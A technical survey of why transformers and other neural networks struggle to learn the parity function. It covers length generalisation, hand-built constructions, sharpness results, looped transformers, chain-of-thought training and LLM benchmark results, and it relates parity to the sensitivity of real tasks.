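The average of the bits does not determine parity when lengths vary. Five ones out of ten bits and ten ones out of twenty both give 0.5, but five is odd and ten is even. A transformer with no position signals and no marker token cannot distinguish the string 1 from the string 11, because every average it computes is the same for both. It needs a source of length information, such as a marker token at the start or end, whose share of the average shrinks as the string grows.

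On strings longer than any in training, the attention average takes values between those the network was trained on, and the marker's share of that average is smaller than in any training example. The training loss does not constrain the feed-forward layer's output for these inputs.

The counting network with ReLU units shows what is likely to happen on longer strings. Suppose it has 20 hidden units and is right for every count from 0 to 20. Its output at 20 ones is 0. No more units switch on after that, so the output continues in a straight line, to −1 at 21 ones and −2 at 22. The network therefore answers "even" for every larger count, which is right only when the count is even. This gives the alternation between 0% and nearly 100% accuracy that Anil and colleagues saw.

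Lintilhac and Shaikh build a transformer that computes subset parities. Attention averages the relevant bits, and a feed-forward layer stores the parity for each possible sum, using four hidden units per sum. For full parity on strings of length L, the layer stores L + 1 entries, so it lacks some of the entries that longer strings need.

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that this limit also applies to a single transformer layer. In the simplest version of their model, without position signals, attention mixes two lists of numbers, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1, so its output lies on the straight line between them. With h ReLU units, the answer can change at most h + 1 times along a line, for the same reason as in a feed-forward network, so no setting of the weights computes parity on strings of more than h + 1 bits.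 Their experiments use eight hidden units, which makes parity impossible on strings of ten or more bits.

They also measure how common correct solutions are on easier tasks by calculating the chance that a model with weights drawn at random from a fixed range is right on every string of length n. For reporting the first bit, a suitable model's chance does not shrink as strings get longer. For majority, it shrinks roughly as 1/(n log n), because the answer changes only once as the number of 1s increases, but the two counts on either side of that change get closer together as fractions of n. For parity, the chance is zero once n exceeds h + 1. After training on strings of up to 51 bits, models tested at ten times that length were right 100% of the time on the first-bit task and 83% on majority.

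### Transformers that compute parity at every length

With more than one layer, the picture is different, and it took several years to work out.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved the earliest limits. The strongest applies to hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position. For any such transformer and any long enough string, one can fix a small share of the bits, say 10%, so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the length. Flipping a bit that the output does not depend on changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer must get some strings wrong. The proof starts at the first layer and fixes bits that score highly with several heads, so that those heads ignore everything with a lower score. It then does the same for the next layer. Hahn took the idea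 of fixing bits from the proofs about AND and OR circuits, but needed a new argument because a transformer's internal values are not just 0 and 1.

Hahn's limit is weaker for real transformers, which use soft attention and so spread their attention weight over many positions. If the network's weights stay fixed and its layers respond smoothly to their inputs, changing one bit moves the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/L. The network's probabilities for odd and even strings therefore both drift towards ½ as strings get longer, so its answers become less confident but can still be correct.

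Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used this gap to build a two-layer transformer that recognises parity at every length. They place a marker at position 0, and give each position i two extra numbers, which are i/n (where n counts the bits and the marker) and a sign that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. For 10110110, which has five ones, the network works as follows:

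1. The first attention layer averages everything equally, so each position receives the number of ones divided by n, here 5/9. It also receives 1/n from the marker.
2. The feed-forward layer at each position compares this with the position's own i/n. Three ReLU units are enough to output 1/n where the two match and 0 everywhere else. Only position 5 produces a signal.
3. In the second attention layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives a positive result because 5 is odd.

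The construction converts the number of 1s into a position in the string. The positional encodings already alternate between odd and even positions, so the feed-forward layer doesn't have to compute that alternation, and its width need not grow with the length of the string.

Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it was right on random strings of lengths up to 1,000, but with extremely low confidence. When n is even, the final score is at most 2/n² in size. At n = 1,000 that is 0.000002, which gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000005. Layer normalisation can fix this because it divides the values by their spread, which enlarges small differences. In its original form, it lets the loss get as close to zero as desired at every length. However, software packages add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and with that constant the loss rises as strings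 get longer.

The signal i/n is a weakness of the construction because the designer must recalculate it for every position whenever the length changes. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence by adding a third layer, and they used no layer normalisation. Their main idea is to give position i the fixed number i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1), for any function f. The first n of these numbers add up to n·f(n), because the other terms cancel, so their average is f(n). One attention layer can therefore supply any function of the length, although no position's signal depends on the length. The second layer combines this value with the bits so that the position whose index equals the count of ones gets the highest score, and the last layer reads that position's sign.

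This shows that such a network exists, but it would be hard to run. At 1,000 bits, the highest score can exceed the next by only about 10⁻⁸, so the last layer has to multiply the scores by more than 100 million to pick out the right position. The second layer's outputs for 999 and 1,000 ones also differ by only about 10⁻⁸, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so ordinary hardware would treat the two counts as equal.

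Kozachinskiy and Steifer left open whether one layer could do the same. Zhu and Chiang cite a 2026 proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that one layer with one head cannot compute parity at all lengths.

### Why training misses these solutions

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, and the same positional encodings, as their hand-built network. These transformers did not learn parity, and neither did those trained with many other settings.

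One experiment investigated this by varying the weight used to compute the fraction of ones in a hand-built parity network. The correct value is 1. On either side of it, the loss oscillates so fast that gradient descent would struggle to reach 1 even from nearby. If the weight is 1.002 and the string has 500 ones, the network acts as if there were 501 and gives the opposite answer.

The weight must be more precise for strings with more ones. With k ones, the network is right as long as the weight's error is smaller than 1/(2k), which is 2.5% for 20 ones and 0.1% for 500. If training on short strings did find this solution, but with a weight of 1.01, the network would be right on every string with fewer than 50 ones and then start to fail. Nothing in the training data would have pushed the weight closer to 1.

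Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that every transformer that computes parity has a version of this problem. They define sharpness as the average squared change in the output, which is +1 or −1, when all the weights are shifted slightly in a random direction. Sharpness would be 1 if the shift changed every output to 0. They prove that the sharpness of a wide transformer that computes parity reaches about 1 on long enough strings, however small the shift.

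One bit of a long string barely changes the average that attention computes, so the network must amplify the difference, either with large weights or through layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin show that the amplification must grow with the length L, at least roughly as the fourth root of L if the weights stay the same size. Layer normalisation amplifies only when the spread it divides by is tiny. A small random change to the weights usually increases that spread, which removes most of the amplification. The theorem does not imply this obstacle for functions with low average sensitivity, such as majority or the first bit.

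They checked this by training transformers on fixed lengths from 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For the other functions (majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits), it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped to zero at the same moment as sharpness rose steeply.

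Even if some setting of the weights works for strings of every length, training only gets close to it. Any deviation from that setting, however slight, can be expected to make the transformer fail once strings are long enough.

The theorem describes very long strings and does not predict the length at which failure begins. It covers encoders, where each position sees the whole string, and not the causal attention of language models. It also concerns the shape of the loss around a solution, so it does not prove that gradient descent fails to get there. Some of the networks did learn parity at up to 30 bits, and Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not. Lintilhac and Shaikh give another reason for caution about hand-built networks. The upper bound on the sharpness of the networks they built grows with the cube of the number of bits in the parity, but the networks they trained reached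 solutions about a hundred times less sharp.

Transformers also tend to learn less sensitive functions when the string length stays fixed. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random yes-or-no functions of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones. Hahn and Rofin then fitted new transformers to both sets of functions on all 1,024 strings, and the solutions were flatter for the learned functions. These results agree with the bias towards low-order functions that Abbe and colleagues found.

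More training data at short lengths may not help much. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalising transformers in every case, even when a transformer can compute the target exactly. For one restricted class of transformers, any successful algorithm needs training strings whose length grows exponentially.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. This is unlikely to help with parity, because the proof links such transformers to automata that never return to a state they have left, while the parity automaton keeps switching between its even and odd states.

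### Changing the position signals or the attention

Delétang and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar position signals caused the failure. In a string-reversal task, the first layer's activations for 150 symbols looked nothing like those for 40, because the later positions had signals that never occurred in training. But none of the five options they tried for position signals, including leaving them out, made transformers generalise on parity. The 30-bit experiment of Anil and colleagues is also evidence against this explanation, since all its positions were familiar. *ALTA* did find some generalisation with relative positions, so the choice can matter slightly.

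Chiang and Cholak found a remedy for a related problem. Transformers that learned to report the first bit of short strings often failed on strings of 1,000 bits, and those trained on 10 bits did little better than guessing. A longer string spreads attention over more positions, so the first bit receives a smaller share. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, restored that share and gave perfect accuracy for every training length they tried. The change also improved machine translation of sentences longer than those in training.

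Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that this scaling in the first layer does not remove the difficulty for parity. The scaling helps a head concentrate on one position, but parity depends on all of them.

For arithmetic tasks in general, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* reports that new position encodings and attention biases extend generalisation to sequences two to three times the training length.

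### Repeating the same layers

A transformer can also take more steps on longer strings by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. Fan, Du and colleagues (*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, 2024) run the block once per bit and read the answer only after the last round. They add the original input back in at every round and use no position signals.

A simple program can solve parity in repeated rounds. In each round, all the bits move one place to the right, and the program XORs the bit that reaches the answer slot with the value already there. For 1011, the bits arrive in the order 1, 1, 0, 1, and the slot holds 1, 0, 0, 1 in turn. Every round uses the same operation, so the program works for strings of any length.

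The training data contain only strings, final answers and the number of rounds. Training does not require intermediate results because the strings vary in length. The block must produce the answer after seven rounds for a 7-bit string and after eight for an 8-bit string, so it has to do something useful in every round.

After training on strings of up to about 20 bits, the looped model was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40. An ordinary transformer 20 times as deep as the looped model's block did worse, and so did a model that always repeated its block 20 times. Reusing weights was therefore not enough; the number of rounds also had to be matched to the string's length.

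The model needs a rule for when to stop. In the main tests, Fan and colleagues gave it the correct number of rounds. They also tried stopping at the round where its confidence was highest, which worked well when they averaged confidence over many strings of the same length. On tasks such as addition, the answer stopped changing after enough rounds, but this did not happen on parity, where choosing the round from a single string was less reliable.

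Generalising to twice the training length is modest compared with the result of van Rossem and Saxe, whose recurrent network went from 10 bits in training to 10,000. Fan and colleagues say they trained on limited lengths because they lacked computing power, as training has to backpropagate through every round.

It is also unclear how looped transformers work internally. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested them on tasks such as composing the steps of a finite automaton, and found that a model can handle longer problems by exploiting the structure of the task without representing every intermediate state. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) argues that they perform better because looping guides training towards flatter solutions. If that holds for parity, looping would ease the problem that Hahn and Rofin describe.

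The million-bit result in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* also comes from repeating one rule, but the network is convolutional, has only a few dozen parameters, and had much more help in training. It was trained on single steps from random states, with the correct next values given, so it only had to fit the local rule rather than discover it from final answers. At run time it rounds every value to 0 or 1 after each step. The million-bit test used one string, and the 100,000-bit test used ten.

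## What changes when a model writes intermediate steps?

An ordinary language model can get extra rounds of computation by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, much as a looped transformer does by repeating its layers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If it writes out the running parities before the answer, each token adds a full pass through the network, so longer strings get more passes.

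### Eight small problems in place of one large one

Suppose the prompt is 10110110 and the model writes all eight running parities:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last parity written | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next bit of the string | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first step copies a bit, and each later step computes one XOR. In sign form, that XOR is the product of the last parity written and the next sign. Each step therefore has order at most 2, although the parity of the whole string has order 8.

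This makes the search much smaller, because at each step the learner only has to find which input bit to multiply by the latest token. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* uses this in a proof about a series of linear models, one for each token of the chain. Each model after the first receives all the earlier tokens, plus the products of the latest token with each input bit. For 50 bits that is at most 149 numbers, and the correct running parity is always one of them, so a linear model can learn it.

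Shorter chains make each step harder. If the model writes only every fourth running parity of 10110110, the chain has two tokens. The first combines four bits, and the second combines the first token with the other four bits, an interaction of order 5. In general, writing every j-th running parity of an L-bit string takes about L/j steps, each of order at most j + 1.

At each step, the model must also find the next bit of the string. When the running parities come straight after the string, that bit is always L − 1 places before the latest token, where L is the string's length. A model that has learned to look seven places back on 8-bit strings would therefore pick the wrong bits on 9-bit strings. Written steps remove the high-order interaction, but they do not by themselves make a model work on longer strings.

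### Proofs that steps help

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) proves that written steps make a very large difference for subset parity, where the network must also find the relevant bits. The steps form a tree of XORs. If the target is the parity of 8 out of 16 bits, the first four written tokens are parities of two relevant bits each, the next two combine those in pairs, and the seventh is the answer.

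Their transformer has one layer and one attention head, whose attention weights depend only on position. The feed-forward part is a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. Bits are encoded as ±1, so the average of two bits is 0 if they differ and ±1 if they agree, and φ maps that average to their product, which is XOR in this encoding. Since XOR is built in, the network only has to learn which two positions to attend to for each token.

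The shape of φ explains why the steps matter. Near zero, φ(t) is roughly −1 + ct² for some constant c. Early in training, t is an average over many tokens, so t² contains the product of every pair of them. If the loss compares the output with a two-bit parity, only the product of those two bits correlates with the target, and the gradient raises the attention on their positions. If the loss compares the output with the parity of all eight relevant bits, no product of two input bits correlates with the target, so the signal must come from much higher powers of t, which are tiny.

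When the network receives the correct earlier steps during training, it learns any subset parity in a single gradient update. If it must instead read its own output, its first tokens are useless, and later tokens build on them. Kim and Suzuki solve this by using extra data to check each token and a filter that sets a token to zero while the tokens before it carry no information. The number of training steps then grows only logarithmically.

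They also extend the weak-gradient result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to training on a limited set of examples, when the subset's size grows in proportion to L. The proof assumes the worst possible errors in the gradients.

The comparison is not quite like for like, because the chains contain information that the answers alone do not. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16, but only 120 ways to choose the two bits that determine a first-level token. Whoever writes the training chains must already know the subset.

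Lintilhac and Shaikh treat full parity. They start from their hand-built network for subset parities and assume that training finds a solution at least as flat, with weights at least as small. This gives an upper bound on the error after m training examples. Leaving out some detail, the two bounds are

with steps: error ≤ 4L × exp(E₂ − m/8Σ²)

in one pass: error ≤ 4 × exp(E_L − m/8Σ²)

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies between strings, and E_k is larger for parities of more bits k. One part of E_k, the sharpness of the hand-built network, grows at most as the cube of k. When the model writes intermediate steps, k stays at 2, and the factor L comes from adding up the chance of a mistake at each step. When the model answers in one pass, k equals the length L, so the bound grows at least exponentially with L.

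Lintilhac and Shaikh describe the bound with steps as linear in L. However, E₂ also contains terms that depend on the string's length, so the bound grows linearly only if those terms are negligible.

Neither bound proves that one pass must fail. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a one-pass bound above 1 gives no information, and the true error could still be zero. The constants are also very loose. For sums of ten 2-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the fully analytic form of the general bound becomes informative only at about two billion examples. A version that uses a measured value for one term is informative at 8,192 examples.

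### Perfect with a chain, and often without one

One-pass training can succeed. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained four-layer transformers on parity strings of 8 to 256 bits, with one length per model, and tested each model on 10,000 new strings of the length it was trained on.

| Training | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|
| The network writes every running parity, then the answer | 100% at every length |
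| The same networks, with the chain erased at test time | 49.3% to 50.9% |
| No chain, but a label for the running parity at every position | at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, 50% in the other three |
| No chain, and a label for the answer only | 66% at 8 bits, 50% on longer strings |

He and colleagues erased each chain by letting the network write it, then replacing it with filler, random tokens or a fixed template before the network answered. The drop to 50% shows that these networks took their answer from the chain, but it doesn't show that parity requires one, as the third row makes clear.

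The networks in the third row never read a running parity, but training them to predict one at each position was usually enough for them to learn the task. A chain of thought supplies these intermediate labels during training and also lets the network reuse its own results at test time. On parity strings of a fixed length, most of the benefit seems to come from the labels. This is consistent with Butoi and colleagues' results, where next-symbol labels improved the transformer on short strings.

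Networks trained with meaningless filler tokens in place of the chain, and with a label only for the answer, did no better than those in the last row.

Four layers can XOR at most 16 bits by combining them in pairs, so the one-pass networks that succeed on longer strings must combine many bits at once, presumably by counting them. There is no evidence here that they would work at other lengths. The networks in the previous section also did well at the lengths they trained on.

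### Why parity can do without a chain

Whether a network can in principle compute parity in one pass depends on how precisely it stores numbers. If the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the string length, a position can hold the average of all the bits accurately enough to recover the number of 1s. Small threshold circuits (the class TC0) also compute parity by counting the 1s.

If every number has a fixed number of digits, a pass can compute only what a small circuit of AND and OR gates can. Håstad's bound then applies, and the best possible accuracy on long strings is barely above 50%, even with any fixed number of passes. Under that assumption, parity needs a chain that grows with the string. He and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that transformers with hard attention, where each head attends to a single position, need a chain whose length grows in proportion to L.

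They compared parity with a harder problem of the same kind. The group A5 consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The task is to find the overall result of applying n of these rearrangements in sequence. Parity is the same task for a group with only two elements, "keep" and "flip", where the order of the steps makes no difference.

The order of rearrangements matters in A5. Suppose that rotating three objects means moving the first of them to the back. Starting from ABCDE, rotating the first three objects and then the last three gives BCDEA. Rotating the last three and then the first three gives BDAEC. The final arrangement therefore can't be determined only from how often each rearrangement occurs in the list.

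For some groups, small threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute the result even though the order of the elements matters. Theorists believe that no such circuit exists for A5. If they are right, no fixed number of passes is enough to do noticeably better on long lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

The experimental results are consistent with this. With a label at every position but no chain, networks could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. With a full chain, a four-layer network was perfectly accurate at every length up to 128. The networks performed at chance when the chain omitted some of the running results, even if it omitted only every other one. A single pass can easily multiply two extra elements, so the failure in that case looks like a training problem rather than a limit of depth.

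Parity also occurs within the task of finding the combined result of a list of rearrangements. If the list may contain any of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the result is odd exactly when the list has an odd number of odd rearrangements. A network that worked out this parity could rule out half of the possible answers. When He and colleagues trained networks to predict only whether the result was odd, with no intermediate labels, the networks stayed at chance on lists of 16 to 64 rearrangements, in one test even after 120,000 training steps. Networks trained with a label for the running result at every position learned this parity in 21 of 30 runs.

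### When few of the examples show their steps

Text on the internet often gives an answer without the intermediate steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* models this by including the running parities in a share p of the training sequences. In the experiments, transformers quickly learned to continue the sequences with running parities correctly but kept guessing on those without them.

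If the network always writes its most probable next token, it is right only when p exceeds about one third. The threshold follows from simple arithmetic:

1. A long sequence starts with the first running parity, which is the first bit. In a short one the first token is the answer, which equals the first bit half of the time. The first bit is therefore the most probable first token, with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.
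2. Given that token, the sequence is a long one with probability 2p/(1 + p), and it stops there with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p).
3. Carrying on is more probable than stopping only if 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3.

With p = 0.25, if the program always picks the most likely token, the network writes the first bit and stops, so it is right half of the time. On 50-bit strings, it still did this after 12.8 million training sequences. If the program instead samples tokens from the network's probabilities, a quarter of the outputs are complete and correct chains and total accuracy is 62.5%, so the network had learned the rule but rarely used it.

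The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the network generates outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% almost immediately, and the typical output grew from one token to 50.

Of 1,000 random outputs when p = 0.25, about 250 are long, and all of these are correct. About 375 of the 750 short ones are correct by luck. If the program rewards every correct output, 250 of the 625 rewarded outputs are long, which is 40% and already above the threshold. Each round doubles the odds of a long output, so six rounds would be enough even if only 1% of the original data were long. The paper proves this for its linear models, with a reward that checks the whole chain.

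Reinforcement learning made these networks use a method for computing XOR that next-token training had already taught them, so it helps only if they have learned that method. When the researchers started it too early in training, the outputs sometimes grew longer without becoming correct. One of the three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learns only from successes, was also unstable when the reward depended on the final answer alone and the sampling was very random. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded without reinforcement learning.

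### A model that deletes tokens

A model that can edit the string avoids the lookup problem. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) describes a language model that can fill in blanks, turn tokens back into blanks, and insert or delete blanks. For parity, the model learned to look at the first two tokens, delete any zeros, and delete both tokens if they are both 1. It repeats this until fewer than two tokens remain.

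For 10110110 the string goes through these stages:

10110110 → 1110110 → 10110 → 1110 → 10 → 1

Deleting a 0 or two ones doesn't change a string's parity, so if a single 1 remains at the end, the original number of ones was odd. Each step removes at least one token, so a string of L bits needs at most L − 1 steps.

A network of about 200 parameters, trained only on 2-bit strings, gave the right answer on strings of every length tested. An ordinary language model with far more parameters and training strings failed on strings longer than those in its training data.

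Generalising from two bits to any length is less surprising than it sounds, because the four possible 2-bit strings cover the entire rule, much as four transitions define the parity automaton. The training also showed the network the individual edits, not just the answers. The network couldn't have learned from 2-bit strings to ignore the rest of a longer string, so that ability probably comes from the design. The result shows how easy parity becomes once the model works on the same small piece of the problem at every step, but not that the model discovered the method.

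### Large language models

Large language models have to work out a method themselves from a natural-language prompt. Altabaa and colleagues found that they do badly when they must answer immediately. They do better, though not reliably, when they can reason first.

He and colleagues put parity to four Qwen3 models as a story about a coin that someone flips or leaves alone at each step. The models have 4 to 32 billion parameters and could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then made each model state its answer, once with its own reasoning in view and once with filler of the same length in its place. Each entry gives the two accuracies in per cent, over 200 problems:

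| Model | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 / 46 | 76 / 49 | 81 / 47 | 70 / 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 / 46 | 49 / 49 | 47 / 47 | 56 / 49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 / 46 | 95 / 49 | 93 / 47 | 51 / 49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 / 56 | 73 / 51 | 72 / 44 | 91 / 48 |

With filler, every model scores close to chance. Three of the four have exactly the same accuracy at each length, which suggests that they gave one fixed answer to every problem. Qwen3-8B scores almost the same with its own reasoning as with filler, so its answers may not have depended on that reasoning.

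The other numbers are strange. The largest model solves 64% of four-step problems but 91% of sixteen-step problems. Each entry covers 200 problems, so the gap is too large to be chance. The token limit doesn't explain it either, because longer problems need more tokens. The method of forcing an answer may be part of the cause. The table is good evidence that visible reasoning affects these models' performance, but it doesn't reliably show how long a string they can handle.

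*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on strings of 2 to 500 bits. There were 100 strings at each of twelve lengths, and the models could write up to 75,000 tokens. Parity was one of four tasks, along with adding numbers, checking brackets and looking up an item in a list.

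On every task, accuracy fell roughly exponentially with problem length towards a floor. The length over which accuracy dropped substantially grew with model size, but doubling the parameters less than doubled it. Correct answers took more tokens on longer problems. On parity, there was at most weak evidence that larger models needed fewer tokens than smaller ones for strings of the same length.

If a model writes running parities and occasionally makes an error, its accuracy should decline exponentially towards 50%. Laber and colleagues count an unfinished chain as a wrong answer, so a model that often runs out of tokens can score below 50%. That may be why the parity results fit better when each model had its own floor.

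Both model families date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the lengths at which these models fail don't indicate where current ones would fail.

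## How much do parity results say about other tasks?

Hardly anyone needs a neural network to compute parity, but researchers train networks on it to learn how they handle other problems. Parity has several advantages for this. A one-line program labels every string correctly, so nobody has to collect labels or settle disagreements about them. Partial patterns don't help a model predict parity, whereas a model can do well on movie reviews by noticing a few positive words. The experimenter can also make parity harder by raising the string length L and changing nothing else, while longer texts usually differ from shorter ones in subject and vocabulary too.

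The main objection is that parity is an extreme case, so a network might fail on it and still do well on most tasks that people care about. But parity is extreme only in its sensitivity. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) point out in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* that although parity has the highest possible sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer, it can be described very briefly.

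### Targets with stepping stones

A parity gives the learner no hint until it has found all the relevant bits. Other targets of the same order do give hints. Here is one in sign form:

f(s) = s₁ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₂s₃

The target s₁ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₂s₃ takes values between −3 and 3. A network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 3, one for each term. Learning s₁ lowers the error to 2, and learning s₁s₂ lowers it to 1. If the target is s₁s₂s₃ alone, the error stays at 1 until the network learns to use all three bits together.

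Suppose a hidden unit applies a smooth nonlinear function to a weighted sum of all the signs, with small starting weights. The term s₁ pushes the first weight, w₁, almost independently of the other weights. The term s₁s₂ pushes w₂ in proportion to w₁, and s₁s₂s₃ pushes w₃ in proportion to w₁w₂. So w₁ grows first, which strengthens the push on w₂, and growth in both strengthens the push on w₃. If the target is s₁s₂s₃ alone, the push on each of the three weights is proportional to the product of the other two, so with 100 inputs and starting weights of about 0.1, it is initially roughly a hundred times weaker than the push from s₁.

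Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) called this the staircase property and tested it on strings of 30 bits. One target was a staircase of ten terms, from s₁ up to the product of the first ten signs, and the other was that last product alone. With the same training settings, the same five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly but learned nothing useful about the single product. It learned the staircase's terms in order of size. Their theorem covers a less ordinary network, which has sparse random connections and is trained one layer at a time.

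In a follow-up, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz relaxed the condition to require only that the terms can be put in an order where each adds at most one new bit. The sum s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₁s₂s₃s₄ qualifies, but s₁ + s₁s₂s₃ does not, because its second term adds two new bits. They proved that a type of two-layer network can learn a target on a few unknown bits from a number of examples proportional to L only if the target meets this condition. Apart from some degenerate cases, all targets that meet it can be learned this way. A linear method on fixed features needs on the order of L³ examples to learn s₁s₂s₃, with or without the two lower terms.

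In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) count the new bits that the hardest step adds, and call this number the leap. They conjecture that training time grows as L to the power of the leap, or as L² if the leap is 1. With L = 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the conjectured time is 10⁴ for the three-term staircase and 10⁶ for s₁s₂s₃ alone. They prove a version of the conjecture for some functions of Gaussian inputs.

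A parity of k bits has a leap of k, the largest possible for a function of k bits. Failure on parity therefore shows that a network could not make a large leap, but it isn't evidence about targets that don't require one. Majority of three bits, for instance, doesn't require one because it has a term for each single bit. It isn't clear how many real tasks have staircases. The 2021 paper gives the example of recognising a car from its doors and wheels, but its experiments use random bits. Testing a network on a staircase as well as a parity is still useful. If the network learns the ten-term staircase but not the top term alone, it can evidently represent an interaction of order 10, and it failed on the top term because training didn't find the solution.

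### How sensitive is ordinary text?

Flipping a bit has no exact counterpart in a sentence, so Hahn and colleagues replace a group of words with plausible alternatives and check how often the label changes. Their measure, block sensitivity, is the highest total of these rates over any set of groups that don't overlap. On this scale, the parity of L random bits scores L.

They used one language model, XLNet, to propose ten replacements for each group of words, and another, RoBERTa, to label the results. A review that called a movie "gorgeous, witty, seductive" scored 0.93, because only one group of words could turn it negative. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" had three such groups and scored 1.88.

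Among 15 language tasks, simple text classification mostly scored below 3, and its scores stopped rising once sentences were more than a few words long. Tasks that need some reasoning, such as deciding whether one passage implies another or what a pronoun refers to, had the highest averages. The scores are somewhat too low because the researchers could not try every group of words. On 20 short reviews where they could, the average rose from 1.35 to 1.59. They also replaced RoBERTa's labels with people's on two of the tasks, and the two sets of scores agreed closely (correlations of 0.85 and 0.91).

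Tasks with higher sensitivity tended to be harder for simple models. The correlation between a task's sensitivity and a model's improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM trained from scratch. It was −0.05 for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a large amount of text. Hahn and colleagues conjecture that pretraining teaches a model sensitive operations that it can reuse. If so, a small network's failure to learn parity from random starting weights is a poor guide to what a pretrained model can do with text.

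Most of these tasks sort short texts into categories, but people now use language models for work where single symbols matter more. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a graph-search task in which changing the one token that names the target completely changes the answer. This is still far from parity, because the sensitivity is concentrated in that token. Arithmetic is closer, since changing any digit of either number changes their sum, but each digit of the sum depends mainly on two input digits and a carry.

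### Transformers prefer insensitive functions

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs on 40-bit strings, using 30,000 training examples and searching widely for good settings:

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Fails to fit the training strings well | Generalises easily |
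| Parity of 4 unknown bits | Generalises, even with 5% to 20% of training labels wrong | 100% on training strings, about 50% on unseen ones |

The full parity of 40 bits has sensitivity 40, and the subset parity has sensitivity 4. In a separate experiment, transformers and LSTMs trained on 1,000 random strings with random labels until they fitted them perfectly. The transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions.

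Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs for language, even though LSTMs do better on full parity. Transformers do better on subset parity, which matches practice. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overrated LSTMs by testing them on formal languages that suit machines reading one symbol at a time.

The parity results may not carry over to other tasks. On two sentiment datasets, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions, and on variable-length versions of the sparse tasks the two architectures did about equally well. With up to 20 bits, both architectures learned both kinds of parity, and transformers also failed when 5 of 100 bits were relevant. Transformers may be popular simply because they handle long-distance dependencies and train efficiently.

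In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the bias by counting the strings on which flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. Majority has exponentially many of these strings and parity has none. They proved that, once the inputs are long enough, a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely has at least one such string and therefore does not compute parity. A yes-or-no function picked at random from all possible ones has no such string about 37% of the time, so the bias comes from the architecture.

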